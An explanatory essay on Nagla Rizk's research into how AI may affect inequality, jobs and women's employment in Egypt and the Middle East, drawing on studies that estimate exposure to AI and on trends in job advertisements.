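Rizk starts from the region's economic record. Governments put growth and new technology ahead of education, social services and political participation, and the benefits did not trickle down, according to Wright (2021) in *Artificial Intelligence and Inequality in the Middle East*, a summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In Instant Coffee's *Data for Development with Nagla Rizk*, a podcast episode from the London School of Economics, Rizk pointed out that Egypt's economy was growing by 5.1% and Tunisia's by 3.5% on the eve of the 2011 uprisings, but growth rates don't measure how a country shares its income.

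AI enters labour markets that already have too few good jobs. Many of the region's workers have low or medium skills, which put their jobs most at risk of automation, yet governments had done little to retrain them. Young people often have internet skills but cannot find work that uses them. In *Beyond Robots*, an interview for Brandeis University (Rizk and Shah, 2024), Rizk put Egyptian unemployment at 17.1% for people aged 15 to 24 and 22% for those with advanced education.

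Someone who cannot find a job might start a business, and AI can help small firms reach a market. But a start-up needs data to build an AI product, and states in the region hold most national data and release little of it in a usable form. On the podcast, Rizk cited a 2015 estimate that only 1.48% of data in the Arab world was open. Until recently, she said, Egypt's statistics agency published much of its data as PDF files, which are hard for software to process. Cloud computing is often too expensive for small firms. As of March 2024, Egypt also lacked the regulations needed to apply its data protection act. Big companies can cope with these obstacles more easily, so AI may strengthen their lead. Rizk uses the term "data lock" for the control of data by the state and large businesses.

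Rizk concluded that AI could reduce or increase inequality, depending on public policy and where governments invest, according to the research review in *How Exposed Are Workers in MENA to AI?* (AlAzzawi and Hlasny, 2026). She favours better training, more open and detailed data, and a business environment in which small firms can compete. She also wants governments to encourage AI that helps people work, for example in medicine and farming, over AI that replaces them. This distinction is hard for a ministry to apply, because the same chatbot can help one call-centre worker answer questions faster and make her colleague redundant.

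### How the argument has changed

By 2024 Rizk had organised her argument around three tensions. AI can deepen inequality or reduce it. Arab governments have promoted economic freedom more than civil liberties, and large technology companies more than small businesses. These governments have also tended towards "technological determinism", by which she means investing in technology and expecting everything else to follow. She told the podcast that Egypt spent heavily on digital infrastructure in the 1990s and that growth sometimes reached 7%, but that extreme inequality remained.

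Rizk said that the skills machines will replace "are the skills that we have". Her first priority was training, including what she calls "cross-skilling", in which specialists in other fields learn some technology and technologists learn about other fields. She wanted governments to help people build their own livelihoods as well as giving them a safety net.

Rizk acknowledges that workers trained in Egypt may leave. AI companies there told her team that they struggle to keep skilled staff, who move to the Gulf or the global North. Egypt could therefore pay to train people whose work benefits richer countries. Rizk would like Gulf states to lead a regional surge in AI investment, but she calls the will to cooperate the region's biggest challenge. Arafeh (2025), in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, shares her concern about gaps between countries and expects uneven investment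 to widen them. The Economic Research Forum's *The risks of a two-speed AI economy in MENA* makes a similar case about jobs.

Omer Shah, an anthropologist who took part in the Brandeis interview with Rizk, was more pessimistic. He argued that enthusiasm for AI turns political and social problems into technical adjustments. In Mecca, he said, new AI projects rely on the knowledge of pilgrim guides while making their work less visible and less valued. Rizk also thinks technology is not enough, but she believes governments can direct it towards inclusion. They disagree largely about whether governments will do so. Rizk's experience gives Shah's view some support, since she had seen political will mainly where large businesses stood to benefit.

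Rizk and four co-authors were more hopeful in *Artificial Intelligence Futures for the Arab Region* (2025), a report for ESCWA, the United Nations commission for Western Asia. They expected AI models built on Arabic data to help create jobs and businesses, and to make digital services available to people who speak different dialects. They also argued that every country would first have to build the capacity to develop and use AI, which is close to Rizk's earlier position.

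### The 2021 study for the Ministry of Manpower

Rizk and Ayman Ismail studied Egypt's job market with the ILO. According to A2K4D's summary, published by the American University in Cairo, they reviewed existing research and gathered the views of "key stakeholders and informants". They advised the ministry on education and skills, public investment, fiscal incentives, and projects by companies and civil society.

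Ismail named some of the jobs most at risk, which the summary does not list, at a university panel in February 2021. According to Business Forward's *The future of working*, he expected automation to replace call-centre and retail jobs soon, while warehousing, delivery and e-commerce grew. He also thought everyone should learn to code, advice that looks weaker now that AI writes so much code. Rizk focused on bringing the informal sector into the formal economy and on the need for more detailed data. They were speaking at a public event, so their remarks may not match the study's conclusions.

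### Women in the "AI chain"

Rizk applies the same reasoning to each stage of the "AI chain", her term for the process of making and governing AI. She writes in A+ Alliance's *Nagla Rizk* that women are often missing from the data, from the teams that design algorithms and from policymaking. In *Balancing Bias in Feminist AI* (Carver, 2026), she says that if women are invisible in the data, "they will be invisible in the solution ...".

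She has three terms for the problems with data:

- **Data blindness:** official data leave some people out, so policymakers do not see them.
- **Data blur:** totals and averages hide differences between groups, for example when statistics do not separate women from men.
- **Data myopia:** the data describe the people who are easiest to reach, and users assume that everyone else is similar.

The first two definitions come from Rizk's podcast interview. The third follows Wright's summary of her chapter, in which blindness and myopia overlap.

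Suppose a woman sells home-cooked meals on WhatsApp without registering a business. A survey interviewer records her as a housewife, so she isn't counted in the employment figures (blindness). If the interviewer counts her as employed, the published table may combine her with male shopkeepers and mechanics under "self-employed" (blur). A bank trains a credit-scoring system on registered firms, because they have records, and assumes that other businesses behave like them (myopia). The system gives her a low score or none. When officials review lending to small businesses, they find few women like her among the borrowers and may conclude that few want loans.

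Rizk's own example, which involves no AI, is a payment of EGP 500 that the Egyptian government offered informal workers during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government counted about 2.5 million informal workers, while researchers estimated that there were 20 million. Applicants needed an identity card that listed their work as irregular, so a woman whose card listed her as having no work did not qualify. Workers also had to apply online and collect the money from a cash machine with a smart card. The form listed occupations such as carpenter and welder, which are men's jobs in Egypt.

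A seller who is counted also becomes visible to the state and may have to pay tax. Rizk says A2K4D is working with policymakers on tax breaks so that women are not afraid to come forward.

Better data would not solve every problem. Rizk's main example from the region in *Redesigning the Algorithm* (Carver, 2026) is the ride-hailing bonus. Apps pay bonuses for long hours, which disadvantages women who look after children or relatives. Some women make up for it by driving at odd hours, when fares surge, even though this is more dangerous. Perfect records of every driver would not remove this disadvantage, because the bonus rule causes it. Carver does not say how much less women receive in bonuses.

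Rizk also points to the shortage of women designing the systems. In MENA, the gap between women and men is much wider in science and technology jobs than in science and technology degrees. She argues that companies with few women on their design teams are more likely to overlook such problems, and that the resulting systems may then make it harder for women to enter the field.

### What the feminist AI hub has supported

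Rizk describes feminist AI as taking apart "historic biases and ingrained inequalities" and then building systems on principles such as justice and transparency. She leads the MENA hub of an international research network on feminist AI and teaches an AUC course on it.

One is developing Arabic "feminist datasets", as part of a larger project to assess bias in software that processes English and Arabic. A test written in English can miss bias in Arabic. For example, English uses the same word for male and female doctors, but Arabic has a masculine and a feminine form, so a system translating into Arabic has to choose one.

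The other project is the AI tutor for community schools in Upper Egypt. These schools teach girls of different ages in one classroom, so a teacher has to cover several levels of mathematics at once. The tutor is meant to help her by teaching in Arabic and adapting to each girl's age.

Neither Carver's articles nor Rizk's podcast interview gives measured results for either project. A convincing test of the tutor would compare girls' mathematics scores in schools that use it with those in similar schools that do not. For the datasets, researchers would need to show that developers used them and that the developers' systems became less biased.

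### How exposed are Egyptian jobs?

Since Rizk wrote her chapter, economists have begun to estimate which jobs in Egypt AI could affect. Most measure exposure, the extent to which AI could do or change the tasks in a job. An exposed worker may lose her job, do the same job faster or notice little difference. The outcome also depends on wages, the cost of the technology and how well it works in Arabic.

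The most detailed estimate for Egypt comes from the Egyptian Center for Economic Studies (ECES), a think tank in Cairo. For *Redefinition of Work in Egypt*, Dawoud, Habashy and colleagues (2026) collected 28,311 online job advertisements from 2025. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract up to 15 tasks from each advertisement, rank them by importance and judge whether AI could automate them. Primary tasks had a weight of 60%, secondary tasks 30% and minor tasks 10%. A job with one task of each kind would score 60 out of 100 if AI could do only the primary task. ECES economists checked a random sample and agreed with the model more than 90% of the time.

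The average score was 33. The table shows the scores for some of the occupations.

| Occupation | Score out of 100 | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 70 | 358 |
| Customer service clerks | 44 | 1,277 |
| IT professionals | 29 | 2,986 |
| Sales workers | 28 | 1,048 |
| Teachers | 21 | 446 |
| Cleaners and helpers | 11 | 104 |
| Drivers and mobile plant operators | 7 | 148 |

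A score of 33 does not mean that a third of Egyptian jobs will disappear, or even that AI could do a third of the country's work. About 71% of the advertisements were for managers or professionals, and agriculture and most informal work hardly appear. Only 22 advertisements were for government jobs, which many working women depend on. The scores also rely on a 2025 model's estimates of what AI could do, and AI has improved since.

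AlAzzawi and Hlasny used a labour force survey, which covers informal workers too. They combined an index of exposure to AI with one of "complementarity", which measures how likely AI is to assist workers instead of replacing them. In 2023, 25% of Egyptian employment was in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. But "high" means above the median, so the figure is relative and doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace. The indices also rely on descriptions of American jobs, and the same occupation may involve different tasks in Egypt.

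The ILO's estimate of replaceable jobs is much lower. AlAzzawi and Hlasny cite its 2025 finding that AI could automate 2.2% of jobs across 12 Arab countries and enhance 14.6%. It could automate 5.3% of women's jobs and enhance 22.7%, compared with 1.6% and 13.0% of men's. These figures probably exclude Egypt, which the ILO normally groups with Africa.

These estimates support part of Rizk's argument. Women are more exposed than men, largely because many do clerical work. Dawoud and colleagues point out that young graduates often enter formal employment through clerical jobs. Automating those jobs could therefore worsen the youth unemployment that concerns Rizk. But the least skilled workers do not appear to be the most exposed. AlAzzawi and Hlasny found much higher exposure among formal and highly educated workers than among informal ones. AI may harm informal workers more by reducing the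 number of formal jobs they could move into than by replacing them.

Women may also find it harder to switch to safer work. Dawoud and colleagues suggest retraining clerks for jobs in hospitality, tourism or personal services, but in the third quarter of 2025, 77% of advertisements for blue-collar jobs asked for men and only 2% for women. Ismail's prediction that delivery work would grow looks right so far, though most of the new jobs are likely to go to men. Driving and delivery rose from 11% of blue-collar advertisements in early 2023 to 17% in late 2025.

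### Have the job losses begun?

Call centres are a useful test because Ismail predicted job losses there in 2021 and chatbots now do some of the work. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment is still growing rapidly. This growth doesn't rule out job losses from AI, because companies that move call centres abroad can cut staff in rich countries while hiring elsewhere.

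Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may help offshore workers because it makes language less of a barrier to hiring people in other countries. Egypt could gain from that while companies still need people to take calls.

Egyptian job advertisements are less encouraging. Customer service fell from 14% of white-collar advertisements in early 2023 to 8% in the third quarter of 2025, and administration fell from 7.5% to 5.2%. These shares can fall because other fields are hiring more, and Dawoud and colleagues did not test whether AI was the cause. The Union of Arab Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Egyptian Jobs* (2025) reports an ECES finding that demand for administrative and clerical workers declined in the third quarter of 2025, but administration's share of advertisements rose slightly from the quarter before. Both could be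 true if employers advertised fewer jobs overall.

### Could AI bring more women into work?

Rizk sees a more hopeful possibility, in which businesses built on data and AI create work for women and young people. Remote jobs could suit women whose care duties or families keep them close to home, and AI could help them do more skilled work. The ILO's figures give this some support, since AI could enhance about four times as many women's jobs as it could automate.

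There is also evidence that digital jobs can be good ones. *Gender Dynamics in the Digital Economy* (Ben Youssef and Dahmani, 2026), written for the Economic Research Forum, a Cairo-based research network, uses labour force surveys to study women's digital employment in Egypt, Jordan, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates. Digital workers of both sexes were less likely to be informally employed than workers in the wider economy, and women in digital jobs tended to work for medium-sized or large formal firms. The pay gap between women and men in these jobs was relatively small in Egypt, though substantial in Jordan and Tunisia. The paper also cites Viollaz and Winkler's finding that mobile broadband can create job opportunities for women, especially in rural areas.

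However, most of the women who already have digital jobs are highly educated. Ben Youssef and Dahmani found that Egypt's pay gap is small largely because the women who enter these jobs have unusually strong qualifications, so a woman with less schooling could not expect the same result. Access is also unequal, with 65.2% of Egyptian women using the internet compared with 79.3% of men.

AI translation between Arabic and English may lower one barrier for the online sellers in A2K4D's research, who struggled with courses and statistics available only in English. Fortune cites research finding that an early AI feature that translated eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. Translation could help an Egyptian craftswoman describe her goods to foreign buyers, although she would still need an affordable way to ship them and receive payment.

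Remote jobs are scarce. Work-from-home jobs fell from 4.4% of white-collar advertisements in early 2023 to less than 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025, and part-time jobs fell from 3.8% to 1.2%. Some remote work, including the online data tasks that Raymond and colleagues studied, may never appear on Egyptian job sites. But for a woman looking for a regular job with an Egyptian employer, the main obstacle is that very few companies offer remote ones.
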